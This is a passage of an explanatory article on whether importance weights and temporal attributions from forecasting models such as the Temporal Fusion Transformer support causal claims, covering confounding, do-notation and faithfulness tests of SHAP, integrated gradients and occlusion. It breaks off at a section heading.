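# Whether variable importance and temporal attribution in forecasting models can support causal claims

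## What a forecast, an explanation and an intervention each ask

A forecasting model predicts later values of a series, called the target, from the series' own past and from other variables. Retailers use such models to plan stock, and researchers have built others to plan treatments and predict inflation. Some models come with an explanation of each forecast, which gives every input variable, or every past day, a score called an attribution that indicates how much it contributed to the forecast. Readers often interpret attributions causally and assume that changing an input with a high score would change the outcome. Causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of actions, addresses whether attributions can support that interpretation.

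Suppose a grocery shop has three years of weekly records for one brand of crackers, covering units sold, price, promotions and holidays. A model trained on these records forecasts sales well, and its attributions rank price as the most important input. The manager might want to know what sales will be next month, what the model relied on for that forecast, and what sales would be if the shop charged a different price.

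The manager can check the forecast by waiting a month. A data scientist can check the attribution by experimenting on the model, for instance by withholding the price and seeing how much the forecast changes. Neither can check the effect of a price change as directly, because the shop charged only one price in each past week and has no record of what it would have sold that week at another.

Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, distinguish prediction, which maps recorded inputs to recorded outputs, from counterfactual prediction, which concerns what would have happened under a different action. In their example, an algorithm that predicts deaths among heart failure patients may identify prior hospitalization as a useful predictor, but nobody would conclude that hospitals should stop admitting people. Prediction needs data,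 an algorithm and a measure of accuracy. A causal estimate also needs knowledge of how the system works, usually in the form of assumptions that the data cannot verify. Hernán and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can measure the accuracy of a causal inference from observational data, meaning data collected without an experiment.

Attributions describe the model but are easily mistaken for descriptions of the shop. Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, points out that a merchant who reads that a promotion "added 40 units" will plan the next promotion on it. Iyer distinguishes faithful explanations, which correctly describe what the model computes, from explanations that are correct about the world, and an explanation can be one without being the other. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, applies the same limit to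 attributions for a sales model of the grocery chain Corporación Favorita. A large attribution to promotions means that the model relies on the promotion signal, but does not show whether promotions cause sales.

### What a model learns from recorded data

Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimise its average error on the recorded data. The measure of error determines which quantity the model learns to forecast, and *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) treats this point in general form. Suppose the cracker records contain three weeks with identical inputs and sales of 80, 90 and 130 units. The single forecast with the smallest squared error is the mean, 100, and the one with the smallest absolute error is the median, 90. Real records seldom contain exact repeats, so the model has to generalise from similar weeks, but the target stays the same. A model that minimises squared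 error approximates the conditional expectation E[Y | X = x], the average of the outcome Y among the cases in which the inputs X had the value x.

Many forecasting models produce quantiles instead, so that a planner can see a range. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) describes the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network trained to output the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the target at each future step. For a quantile q, the training loss is q for every unit by which sales exceed the forecast and 1 − q for every unit by which they fall short. With q = 0.9, the loss is 9 for a forecast 10 units too low and 1 for a forecast 10 units too high. Raising the forecast by one unit therefore reduces the loss by 0.9 when sales are above it and increases the loss by 0.1 when they are below it. These changes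 balance when sales fall below the forecast nine times in ten, so the average loss is lowest when the forecast is the conditional 90th percentile.

Means and quantiles both summarise a conditional distribution, P(Y | X), which describes how the outcome was distributed in the recorded cases with those inputs. This is an association, and it also reflects whatever caused the inputs to take those values. If the shop cut the price of crackers whenever the manager expected a rush, the low-price weeks on record are also the busy weeks, and a good forecast for a low-price week has to reflect both the price and the rush.

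Forecasts can benefit from associations that are not causal. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate a subscription business and train a model to predict which customers will renew. Customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, because heavy users need the product and also encounter and report more bugs. The finance team can use that pattern to estimate revenue, and its estimates would be less accurate without it. But in the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and encountering one makes renewal less likely, so a team that read the attribution as causal and introduced bugs to keep customers would reduce renewals.

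### Three kinds of input

Forecasting models differ in which inputs they accept, and the differences matter for what a user can ask of them. Lim and colleagues write a quantile forecast made at time t for τ steps ahead as

ŷ(q, t, τ) = f_q(τ, y_{t−k:t}, z_{t−k:t}, x_{t−k:t+τ}, s)

Here y is the target over a window of k past steps. The vector s holds fixed attributes, such as the store and the item. The vector z holds variables known only up to the present, which on the Favorita data include the number of transactions and the price of oil. The vector x holds known-future inputs, whose values are available up to t + τ, such as the day of the week, holidays and planned promotions. Among these, national holidays and promotions received the largest typical weights, which Lim and colleagues describe as the greatest influence "on sales forecasts". That wording is accurate because it claims an influence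 on the forecasts, not on sales.

Not every current model takes all three kinds of variable. According to the user guide in *Chronos-2* (2026), Amazon's pretrained forecasting model accepts future values for some variables but does not yet accept fixed attributes. Models can also treat the same variable as different kinds. Kechyn gave the Favorita model only past promotions, reasoning that a shop may not know its promotion schedule when it makes the forecast. An earlier model on the same data also received the schedule for the days ahead.

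Price usually enters a forecasting model as a known-future input, like the calendar, because the shop sets it in advance. Expected sales don't affect which days are Saturdays, but a manager may well have lowered a price because they expected strong sales. The model receives both variables as columns of numbers, with no information about how their values were determined.

Known-future inputs also make it easy to run a what-if forecast, in which the user changes the planned price, reruns the model and reads the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of the change. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) write in *WhatIf-Bench* that the model estimates P(X_F | X_H, Z_H, Z_F), the distribution of the target's future given its history and the other variables' past and future values. They add that whether the forecast responds correctly to a changed input is an interventional question,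 which real data seldom settle. Bai (2026) argues in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* that a model that predicts observational data as well as possible will by default answer a what-if question with an association, unless its inputs include the variables needed to separate association from effect and the model uses them.

### Causes drawn as arrows

Which variables those are depends on what causes what, which a causal diagram shows. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one to another if changing the first while holding everything else fixed would change the second. For the crackers, the diagram might have arrows from price to sales and from expected demand to both price and sales.

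In this diagram expected demand is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment (here the price) and the outcome. In *Pricing Engine* (2018), the confounder is the holiday season, which an analyst at a toy retailer overlooks. The direction of the distortion depends on how the shop sets its prices. Hong, Hwang and Shankar's *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) considers a retailer that discounts more deeply when it expects strong demand, which makes low prices appear to cause sales that the demand would have brought anyway. *Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (Schultz, Stephan and colleagues, 2023), a study from the online fashion retailer Zalando, simulates a shop that marks articles down when they are selling too slowly to clear by the end of the season. Its deepest discounts fall in weeks when demand is weak, which would make discounting look less effective than it is. Price could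 have the same high importance ranking in either shop.

A mediator lies on the path from treatment to outcome. If a lower price draws more people into the shop and they buy crackers, footfall is a mediator, and an analyst who compares only weeks with equal footfall removes that part of the price's effect from the estimate. Mediators are one reason not to adjust for every variable on record. Hernán and colleagues give the example of smoking in pregnancy, which lowers birthweight and raises infant mortality. Among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked have lower mortality than those whose mothers did not, so an algorithm that adjusts for birthweight because it predicts death well can make smoking look beneficial.

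A proxy is a variable that predicts the outcome because it stands in for a cause. Suppose the manager puts extra staff on the rota for weeks that look busy. The rota then predicts cracker sales, even if extra staff don't increase them. In Dillon and colleagues' subscription example, the proxy is advertising. Spending per customer has no effect on renewal, but it depends closely on usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal. Because the model was constrained to stay simple, it relied on the one variable that summarised the others, and advertising ranked among its three most important inputs. An effect of advertising on renewal seems plausible, unlike the effect of reporting bugs, so the company might have discovered the mistake only after raising the budget.

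### Potential outcomes and do(X = x)

Causal inference has two common notations for the effect of an action. In the potential outcomes notation, which goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin, Y(a) is the value the outcome would take if the treatment were a. For a shop that sells crackers, Y(2.00) is the sales it would make in a given week at a price of 2.00, and Y(2.50) is the sales it would make in the same week at 2.50. The shop observes only one of these.

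The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x, overriding whatever would otherwise have determined it. In the diagram, the intervention deletes every arrow into X and leaves the rest in place. P(Y | X = x) describes sales in the weeks when the price happened to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) describes sales if somebody fixed the price at x regardless of the demand they expected. Hong and colleagues put the manager's problem in these terms. A model that minimises prediction error learns E[q | p, x], where q is units sold, p is price and x is the other recorded inputs, but the pricing decision requires E[q | do(p), x].

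A forecast and an intervention can give the same answer. If the shop had set its prices by lottery, no arrow would lead into price and the records would show the effect directly. The answers also agree when every confounder is among the inputs x. They differ when the shop sets prices in response to something missing from the records, and forecast accuracy does not reveal the difference. Using real supermarket records, Hong and colleagues found that the models with the lowest forecast error predicted unchanged or higher sales after a 10% price rise in a substantial share of cases. That test checks only the direction of the response, because the true size of the effect in those records is unknown.

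To get from recorded data to an effect, an analyst has to assume something about how the data arose. Schultz and colleagues name the usual assumptions and then decline to make them, because their aim is a better forecast and they doubt that they have adjusted for every confounder. For treatments that repeat over time, such as a weekly price, they are:

- consistency: a week in which the shop in fact charged price a shows the sales Y(a);
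- sequential ignorability: at each step, given the recorded past, the price the shop charges is independent of the potential outcomes;
- positivity: every price under consideration had some chance of occurring for every history that occurs.

### Two technical uses of the word "causal"

The literature on forecasting models also uses "causal" in an unrelated sense, to mean that a prediction cannot depend on later values. *WaveNet* (2016) introduced a neural network for generating audio that is built from causal convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter along a series, and the causal kind uses only present and earlier values. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many forecasters, exclude later values with a causal mask. For each position in the input, a transformer computes a weighted average over the positions, and the mask removes the weights on later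 ones. In a footnote, *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) explains the term as the built-in assumption that future inputs should not affect past ones.

During training, the mask prevents a model from using the values it is supposed to predict, but it does not remove confounding. A masked model trained on the cracker records has only earlier weeks to learn from, and in those weeks low prices still coincide with busy shops. Kechyn's paper uses both senses of "causal" within a few pages. Its forecaster enforces "causality" by padding the start of each series with zeros, and the paper warns that its attributions are not claims about causal structure in the data.

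Granger causality also concerns prediction. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other beyond what the rest of the available information provides. Some forecasters report attention weights to show which past days mattered, but these weights do not establish even Granger causality. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review of the field, states that the weights alone are not tests of whether Granger causality is absent.

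## What variable selection weights and temporal attributions measure

Some forecasting models compute attributions while making a forecast. The best known is the Temporal Fusion Transformer of Lim and colleagues, which produces a weight for every input variable and another for every past time step. For other models, an analyst can compute attributions by running a separate procedure on the trained model. These scores tend to be shown in similar bar charts, but the height of a bar means something different for each kind of score.

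### The variable selection network

Take one past week in the cracker records, with four variables: units sold, price, promotion and holiday. The network processes them in four steps.

First, it turns each variable into an embedding, a vector of fixed length (240 numbers in the retail model). It applies a learned linear transformation to a continuous variable such as price, and it learns a separate vector for each value of a categorical variable such as holiday. At time t, ξ_t^(j) is the embedding of variable j, and Ξ_t is all the embeddings laid end to end.

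Second, a small network scores all the variables together. Its inputs are Ξ_t and a context vector c_s, which summarises the fixed attributes. Its output is one score per variable. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which makes the results positive and makes them add up to 1:

v_t = softmax(GRN_v(Ξ_t, c_s))

The entries of v_t are the variable selection weights. GRN stands for gated residual network. It adds a nonlinear transformation of its input to the input itself, and a learned gate sets how much of the transformation is added. The scoring network receives every variable at once, so price can have a high weight in a holiday week and a low one in an ordinary week. The context vector also lets the weights differ between stores.

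Third, each embedding goes through a gated residual network of its own, which receives no other variable:

ξ̃_t^(j) = GRN_j(ξ_t^(j))

Fourth, the network adds up the processed vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

ξ̃_t = Σ_j v_t^(j) ξ̃_t^(j)

The later layers receive this one vector in place of the week's separate variables. The model has separate selection networks for fixed attributes, past inputs and known-future inputs, and the weights within each network add up to 1.

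### A share without sign or units

Suppose the scores for price, promotion and holiday are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A chart of these weights would show price with about two thirds of the importance. But each weight multiplies its variable's processed vector, and these vectors can differ in size. If their sizes are 0.1, 1 and 5, the products have sizes 0.067, 0.245 and 0.450, so the holiday contributes most to the sum despite having the smallest weight.

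Each processing network ends with a normalisation that brings its vector to a standard scale. This limits differences in size between the variables' vectors but does not rule them out, because learned factors specific to each variable then rescale the vectors. Even vectors of equal size can affect the forecast unequally, since later layers may amplify some directions of a vector and suppress others.

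The weights also depend on which other variables are present. If the shop adds a fourth variable whose score is 2, the weight of price falls from 0.665 to 0.399, although its own score has not changed. In the electricity and traffic data that Lim and colleagues used, the only fixed attribute is the identifier of the customer or the road. It has no other variable to share the weight with, so its weight is 1.000 in every forecast, and would be even if the later layers ignored it.

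A weight also does not show whether a variable raised or lowered the forecast, so a weight of 0.4 on price is compatible with either. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism, and adds that the weights do not sum to the forecast and that it is unclear how the weights on past inputs relate to those on future inputs. In the Favorita grocery data, for example, promotions have a typical weight of 0.075 among the eleven past inputs and 0.170 among the eight future inputs. An equal split would give 0.091 and 0.125, so promotions are below an equal share in the past set and above it in the future set, and no rule combines the two weights into an overall importance.

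### The published importances

Lim and colleagues collected the weights over the test set of each of four datasets and reported their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The table gives the two largest medians in the sets that had more than one input.

| Data | Inputs | Largest median weight | Next largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery sales | fixed | item number, 0.230 | store number, 0.161 |
| Grocery sales | past | past sales, 0.324 | national holiday, 0.138 |
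| Grocery sales | future | national holiday, 0.220 | promotion, 0.170 |
| Electricity | past | hour of day, 0.462 | past consumption, 0.359 |
| Electricity | future | hour of day, 0.738 | time index, 0.137 |
| Road traffic | past | past occupancy, 0.473 | hour of day, 0.296 |
| Road traffic | future | hour of day, 0.781 | time index, 0.119 |
| Stock volatility | past | past volatility, 0.647 | daily returns, 0.158 |
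| Stock volatility | future | day of month, 0.635 | day of week, 0.072 |

These rankings are plausible as descriptions of which inputs help with forecasting. The item and store numbers rank highest among the fixed attributes because they distinguish one series from another, which lets the model learn what is particular to each product or store. But renumbering an item should not change its sales.

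The electricity result is similar. Consumption follows a strong daily cycle, so the hour of day and past consumption contain much of the same information, and the model put more weight on the hour. Consistent with this, when Lim and colleagues replaced the layer that processes neighbouring hours with a simple encoding of position, the median forecasts improved for electricity but got worse for the other three datasets.

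Weights can also vary widely around their median. In the volatility data, the weight on the day of the month has a 10th percentile of 0.069 and a 90th percentile of 0.913, so it dominates the future inputs in some forecasts and has little weight in others.

Users seldom see these qualifications. The explainer in the forecasting library Darts, documented in *TFT Explainer for Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFTModel)*, averages the selection weights over time steps, multiplies them by 100 and labels the axis "Variable importance in %". Arik and Pfister (2021), two of the model's creators, write in the blog post *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* that the weights let one observe "how different variables impact retail sales", whereas the paper itself had described an influence on the forecasts.

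The model is still widely used. In *Interpretable Short-Term Electric Load Forecasting*, Nicola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) list recent applications to motorway speeds, solar power and bus emissions, and use it to forecast the hourly electricity demand of a building at the University of Palermo. Given a week of history, it forecast the next day's demand with an average error of 7.40%, compared with 9.87% for the next best model they tested. Past demand had the largest selection weight, and sunlight had the largest among the weather variables. When they retrained the model with the lowest-ranked inputs removed, accuracy did not fall in proportion to the weight removed, and only the loss of past demand caused a sharp rise in error.

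The Temporal Fusion Transformer is no longer reliably the most accurate option. On German grid data, Hertel and colleagues measured a typical error of 391 megawatts for it and 263 for a plain transformer. They attribute part of the gap to Christmas, because the Temporal Fusion Transformer's mask prevented it from using holidays later in the week when it forecast the days before them.

### Attention to past time steps

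The Temporal Fusion Transformer's second type of score is its attention weights over time steps. The attention layer uses learned transformations to compute a query, a key and a value from each step's vector. For a given step, the layer outputs a weighted average of the values. The weight on an earlier step depends on how well that step's key matches the given step's query, and a softmax again makes the weights add up to 1.

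Transformers usually compute several such averages in parallel, called heads, and each head transforms the values differently. Suppose one head puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on Monday and Tuesday, and another puts 0.2 and 0.8. The average weight is 0.5 for each day, but it describes nothing the layer computed, because the 0.8 and the 0.2 on Monday multiply different vectors. Lim and colleagues therefore made all heads share one set of values. The layer's output for a forecast τ steps ahead, up to a final linear transformation, is then

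β(t, τ) = Σ_n α(t, n, τ) θ̃(t, n)

Here α(t, n, τ) is the weight on position n, averaged over the heads, and θ̃(t, n) is the shared value at that position. In the example, the weights of 0.5 and 0.5 now describe exactly what the layer computes. This is what "interpretable" means in the description of the model's attention.

The formula is exact for the vectors θ̃(t, n), but these are not the raw inputs of day n. Before the attention layer, a recurrent layer processes the window from the oldest step to the newest, updating a running memory at each step. The vector for Wednesday can therefore contain information about a promotion that ran on Monday. If the attention weight on Wednesday is high, the useful information may have come from Wednesday, from Monday or from the change between them.

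Information can also reach the forecast without passing through the attention layer. The model has a gated skip connection around the whole attention block:

ψ̃(t, τ) = LayerNorm(φ̃(t, τ) + GLU(ψ(t, τ)))

In this formula, φ̃(t, τ) comes from the recurrent stage, ψ(t, τ) from the attention block, and GLU is a learned gate. If the gate is nearly closed, the forecast depends almost entirely on the recurrent stage, whose memory already covers the past. The attention weights would still add up to 1 and show peaks when plotted.

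Lim and colleagues found that attention weights peaked at daily intervals for electricity and traffic. Grocery sales showed a weaker weekly pattern, with most of the weight on the last few days. For volatility, the weights were spread evenly over the past year, which amounts to a moving average. The researchers also measured how far the pattern for each forecast departed from the average pattern. For the S&P 500, the largest departures coincided with turbulent periods such as the 2008 financial crisis.

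Nicola and colleagues found daily peaks too, at around 11 or 12 o'clock. The peaks stayed at the same hours whether the model was forecasting 6, 12, 18 or 24 hours ahead, although past evenings might seem more relevant to an evening forecast. Nicola and colleagues suggest that the attention layer supplies general information about the size of the daily peak, which a later layer adapts to the hour being forecast. If so, the chart shows which hours are informative about the building in general, but not which past hours determined a particular forecast.

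### Hidden attention in state-space models

Newer forecasting models often replace attention with a state-space layer, of which Mamba is the most common kind. A state-space layer has no attention weights to display, but Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed how to derive comparable numbers from its equations. The layer keeps a state h, updates it with each new input x and computes an output y from it:

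h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t,  y_t = C_t h_t

Starting from an empty state, one can substitute each state into the next until only the inputs remain. The output at step i is then a weighted sum of all inputs up to that step, and the weight on the input at step j is

α̃_{i,j} = C_i (A_i A_{i−1} ⋯ A_{j+1}) B_j

B_j determines how strongly the input at step j enters the state, the product of the A matrices determines how much of it remains at step i, and C_i determines how much of that reaches the output. For example, if the state is a single number, with B and C equal to 1 and every A equal to 0.5, the latest four inputs have weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. In Mamba, these matrices depend on the input. If A is 0.01 at some step, it multiplies the weights on all earlier inputs by 0.01.

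Unlike a transformer's attention, hidden attention uses no softmax, so its weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. It also has far more weights. Ali and colleagues compare a small image model with 384 channels, each with several weight matrices, to a transformer with three heads. An analyst has to reduce all these weights to one number per time step, and the chart depends on the method used. Isaac, Collin and Patel (2025) do this in *SSM-CGM*, a glucose forecaster that keeps the Temporal Fusion Transformer's selection networks. They add up absolute values across channels, which removes the signs, and rescale the totals to sum to 1. They also omit a direct path from the current input to the output so that it does not dominate the result.

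As with attention, x_j is the input to the layer, not the raw observation. In a Mamba block, a convolution mixes neighbouring steps before the state-space layer, and a separate gate multiplies that layer's output.

### Scores computed after training

Lim and colleagues built importance scores into their network partly because they considered the usual explanation methods unsuitable for time series, in which neighbouring steps depend on one another. Those methods work on many kinds of model, but they all compare the forecast with the model's forecast for a different input, so the choice of that input affects every score.

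Occlusion is the simplest attribution method. As *TIMING* (2025) describes it, the analyst replaces one value with zero or random noise and records how much the prediction changes. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) report in *TempShap* that occlusion tends to give too little credit to inputs that can substitute for each other. For example, if the forecast is the larger of two inputs and both equal 1, replacing either with zero changes nothing, so both score zero although the forecast depends on them.

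Integrated gradients starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. A gradient at a single point can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than it was at x = 0. Their method therefore chooses a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

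IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

For the flat function with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the forecast and the baseline forecast. For an image, the baseline might be a black picture. Sales data have no obvious equivalent, because a price of zero isn't neutral. Analysts often use the average, and the scores then explain only why a forecast differs from the forecast for an average week. Hertel and colleagues point out that the day of the week doesn't even have a meaningful average.

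SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the inputs are the players. The analyst adds them one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected forecast, and averages the change over every possible order. For input i among n inputs,

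φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of inputs that do not contain i, and f(S) is the expected forecast when only the inputs in S are fixed at their actual values. The scores and the average forecast add up to the forecast.

Unlike a selection weight, a SHAP score has a sign and units. Suppose a linear model forecasts 40 fewer packets of crackers for each 1.00 increase in price. If the inputs are independent, the SHAP score for price is the coefficient times the difference between the price and its average. In a week when the price is 2.00 and the average is 2.50, the score is −40 × (2.00 − 2.50), or +20 packets. This score describes the model's forecast, though it resembles an estimate of a discount's effect on sales.

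Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the analyst has to estimate f(S) by filling the gaps, usually with values drawn from past data. Drawing them independently creates impossible weeks. Hertel and colleagues give the example of a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon. In their setting, with 2,184 input values, a common approximation also needs 4,368,000 model runs to explain one forecast. They instead train a transformer with random groups of inputs hidden, so that it can forecast directly from any subset of the groups.

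These methods can disagree about the same forecast without any of them making a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the smaller of two numbers. Suppose a model forecasts the packets a warehouse will ship as the smaller of its stock and its orders, with 100 packets in stock and 300 on order. With a baseline of zero for both, the scores are:

| Method | Stock | Orders | Total |
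|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Integrated gradients | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Shapley values | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Occlusion gives each input full credit, because removing either one reduces the forecast to zero. Integrated gradients credits only the stock, because it is the smaller input all along the path. Shapley values split the credit, because each input changes the forecast only if it is added last. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values "somewhat subjective".

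### Adapting the scores to time series

In a time series the inputs form a grid of variables and time steps, and a single player can be defined in different ways. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) treats a player as one variable across all time steps, all variables at one time step, or a single cell of the grid, and replaces those inputs with average values from the training data. Because the number of combinations doubles with each added time step, the method first searches backwards for the point before which all inputs have a negligible joint score, and treats those older steps as one player.

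Other versions change what the score measures. Zhao and colleagues treat each cell as a player but divide up the model's accuracy instead of its forecast, so a high score means the cell reduced the error, not that it raised the prediction. This requires the actual outcome, so it can only be done in retrospect. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) describes several more. Dynamask learns which cells to blank out while keeping the mask smooth over time, FIT measures how far an input shifts the whole predicted distribution, and WinIT combines the effects of removing an input over a window of steps.

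Bento and colleagues tried their attribution method on a model that detects when a fraudster has taken over a bank account. In the cases the model flagged, the latest event accounted for only 41% of the score on average, so the earlier history also contributed to it. The client's age also had a notably high attribution, which suggested that the model might treat age groups differently. It took a separate audit of the model's errors to confirm that it produced more false alarms for older clients.

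## Whether an attribution is true of the model

An attribution is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. Suppose a data scientist reports that a forecast of 120 packets of crackers depended heavily on the price. If the attribution is faithful, changing the price given to the model while leaving its other inputs alone will change the forecast substantially. This is a causal claim about how the model's input affects its output, not about how price affects what customers buy.

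Claims about the model are much easier to test than claims about the shop. The data scientist can run the model on the same week at a price of 2.00 and again at 2.50 and observe both potential outcomes, but can observe only one in the shop. Confounding is not a problem either, because the data scientist sets the model's price input directly, whereas in the shop an expected rush may influence the price.

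The test needs a definite prediction, and some scores imply one more clearly than others. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change in an input, and an occlusion score is the measured effect of replacing the input with a chosen value. Attention weights and variable selection weights don't imply such exact predictions, so researchers who test them usually assume that masking a highly weighted input should change the forecast more than masking a lightly weighted one.

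### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test starts from the full input and masks its parts one at a time, from highest to lowest attribution. The analyst records how far the forecast has moved after each step, then repeats the test with the parts masked in random order. Suppose that masking price, then holiday, then promotion moves a forecast by 30, 45 and 50 packets, while random orders move it by 15, 32 and 50 on average. Both end at 50 because every input is masked by then, but the attribution order moves the forecast further in the first two steps, and the mean gap over the three steps is about 9 packets. An insertion test starts from a fully masked input and reveals the parts from highest to lowest attribution. A faithful ranking should recover the original forecast sooner than a random one.

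Masking inputs cumulatively matters because a model can use one input in place of another. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on data in which two inputs were noisy copies of one signal. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, the effects of removing each one alone added up to half the effect of removing both, while Shapley values credited the pair with 104% of its joint effect. At a correlation of 0.20, the results from single removal and Shapley values were indistinguishable.

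Kechyn applied both tests to a single network that forecasts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90 days of sales and promotions. The network covers all 174,685 combinations of store and item in the Favorita data. On a random sample of 30 series, the gap averaged 0.22 for deletion and 0.27 for insertion. Gaps this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001 for deletion and p < 0.01 for insertion), and they changed little when Kechyn redrew the background data for the SHAP scores.

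The result holds on average but is weaker for individual series. The deletion and insertion gaps had standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44, so if they are normally distributed, roughly one series in five has a negative deletion gap and one in four a negative insertion gap. A random order is also a weak baseline. Ranking the days by how recent they are might beat it too.

The tests also seem to apply to only one of Kechyn's two kinds of score. The ranking apparently comes from a gradient-based SHAP estimator, which scores every day separately. The explanations meant for planners come from another procedure, which starts from a masked input, reveals groups such as recent trend or promotion in a fixed order, and credits each group with the change in the forecast. These credits always add up to the forecast, but they depend on the order. In the earlier warehouse example, the model forecasts the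 smaller of 100 packets in stock and 300 on order. Revealing either number alone leaves the forecast at zero, so whichever is revealed second gets all the credit.

Kechyn then measured how much the network relied on promotions in 40 series that were on promotion between 15% and 85% of the time. The measure was the average size of the scores on promotion days divided by their average size on other days. The median ratio was 1.02, so in a typical series promotion days counted about as much as other days. The mean was 2.70 because of a few very high values, and about a fifth of the series had a ratio above 2. Adding promotions to the inputs also improved accuracy very little, reducing the error from 0.6137 to 0.6102.

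Kechyn warns that a model's reliance on promotions does not show that they cause sales. The warning applies here because promotions may coincide with other drivers of demand, whose effects the promotion signal partly captures. A ratio near 1 doesn't show that promotions are ineffective, because the network receives only past promotions and so has little opportunity to use them.

### Direct and mediated influence

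Because sales in one week usually resemble sales in the week before (autocorrelation), an earlier week can appear to matter to a model that never uses it. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses this fact to argue against most standard attribution scores, with two scenarios and three very small models.

In the first scenario, sales in week 2 depend partly on sales in week 1:

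X₂ = δX₁ + ε

Here X₁ and X₂ can stand for cracker sales above or below their average, and ε is random noise. Two models forecast week 3:

f₁ = βx₂

f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁

Take β = 1 and δ = γ = 0.5. If sales in week 1 were 20 packets above average, sales in week 2 will on average be 10 above, and so will the forecast from f₁, although f₁ does not contain x₁. Week 1 influences this forecast only through week 2. A score that compares the average forecast across different values of X₁ includes this indirect influence. For f₁, the score equals |βδ| times the mean absolute deviation of X₁, which is above zero.

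For f₂, the score is |βδ + γ| times that deviation. If γ is −1 instead of 0.5, f₂ becomes x₂ − x₁ and the two scores are identical, so no threshold on the score could separate a model that ignores week 1 from one that subtracts it.

In the second scenario there is no noise, so X₂ = δX₁ exactly, and the comparison is between f₁ and a third model:

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

The bracket is zero for every pair of weeks that can occur. If sales are 20 above average in week 1 and 10 above in week 2, f₁ forecasts 10, and f₃ forecasts 15 − 5 = 10. But the gradient of f₃ with respect to x₁ is −γδ, or −0.25. If an analyst replaces week 1 with its average and leaves week 2 unchanged, f₁ still forecasts 10, while f₃ forecasts 15.

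The table gives the scores that eleven methods assigned to week 1. By the paper's standard, the correct score is zero for f₁ and f₃ and above zero for f₂.

| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be above 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
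| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

None of the first eight methods gives correct attributions for all three models. FIT and WinIT, which replace a masked value with one that is plausible given the rest of the series, avoid the false positives but also miss the real influence in f₂. Dynamask passes only because the paper counts the 0.01 it gave f₂ as a detection, while counting the 0.01 that TS-MULE gave f₁ as an error.

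The experiment also contradicts part of the paper's theory. According to one theorem, SHAP gives week 1 a nonzero score in a model like f₁, whether or not the method accounts for the dependence between inputs, but KernelSHAP gave it a score of 0.00. KernelSHAP fills in missing inputs without regard to the ones present, and x₁ does not appear in f₁, so changing x₁ cannot change the forecast. The derivation does apply to versions of SHAP that fill in week 2 with values typical for the given week 1.

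Whether the nonzero scores for f₃ are mistakes depends on the definition of faithfulness. If faithful scores show whether setting an input changes the output, these scores are correct, because f₃ responds to x₁. Under the paper's definition, however, two models that agree on every input that can occur must receive the same scores. Hertel and colleagues describe a similar choice between explanations that are "true to the model" and "true to the data". Knowing that f₃ reacts when the usual pattern breaks would help an engineer who worries about corrupted records, but not a planner who only ever sees ordinary weeks.

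### Inputs that never occur

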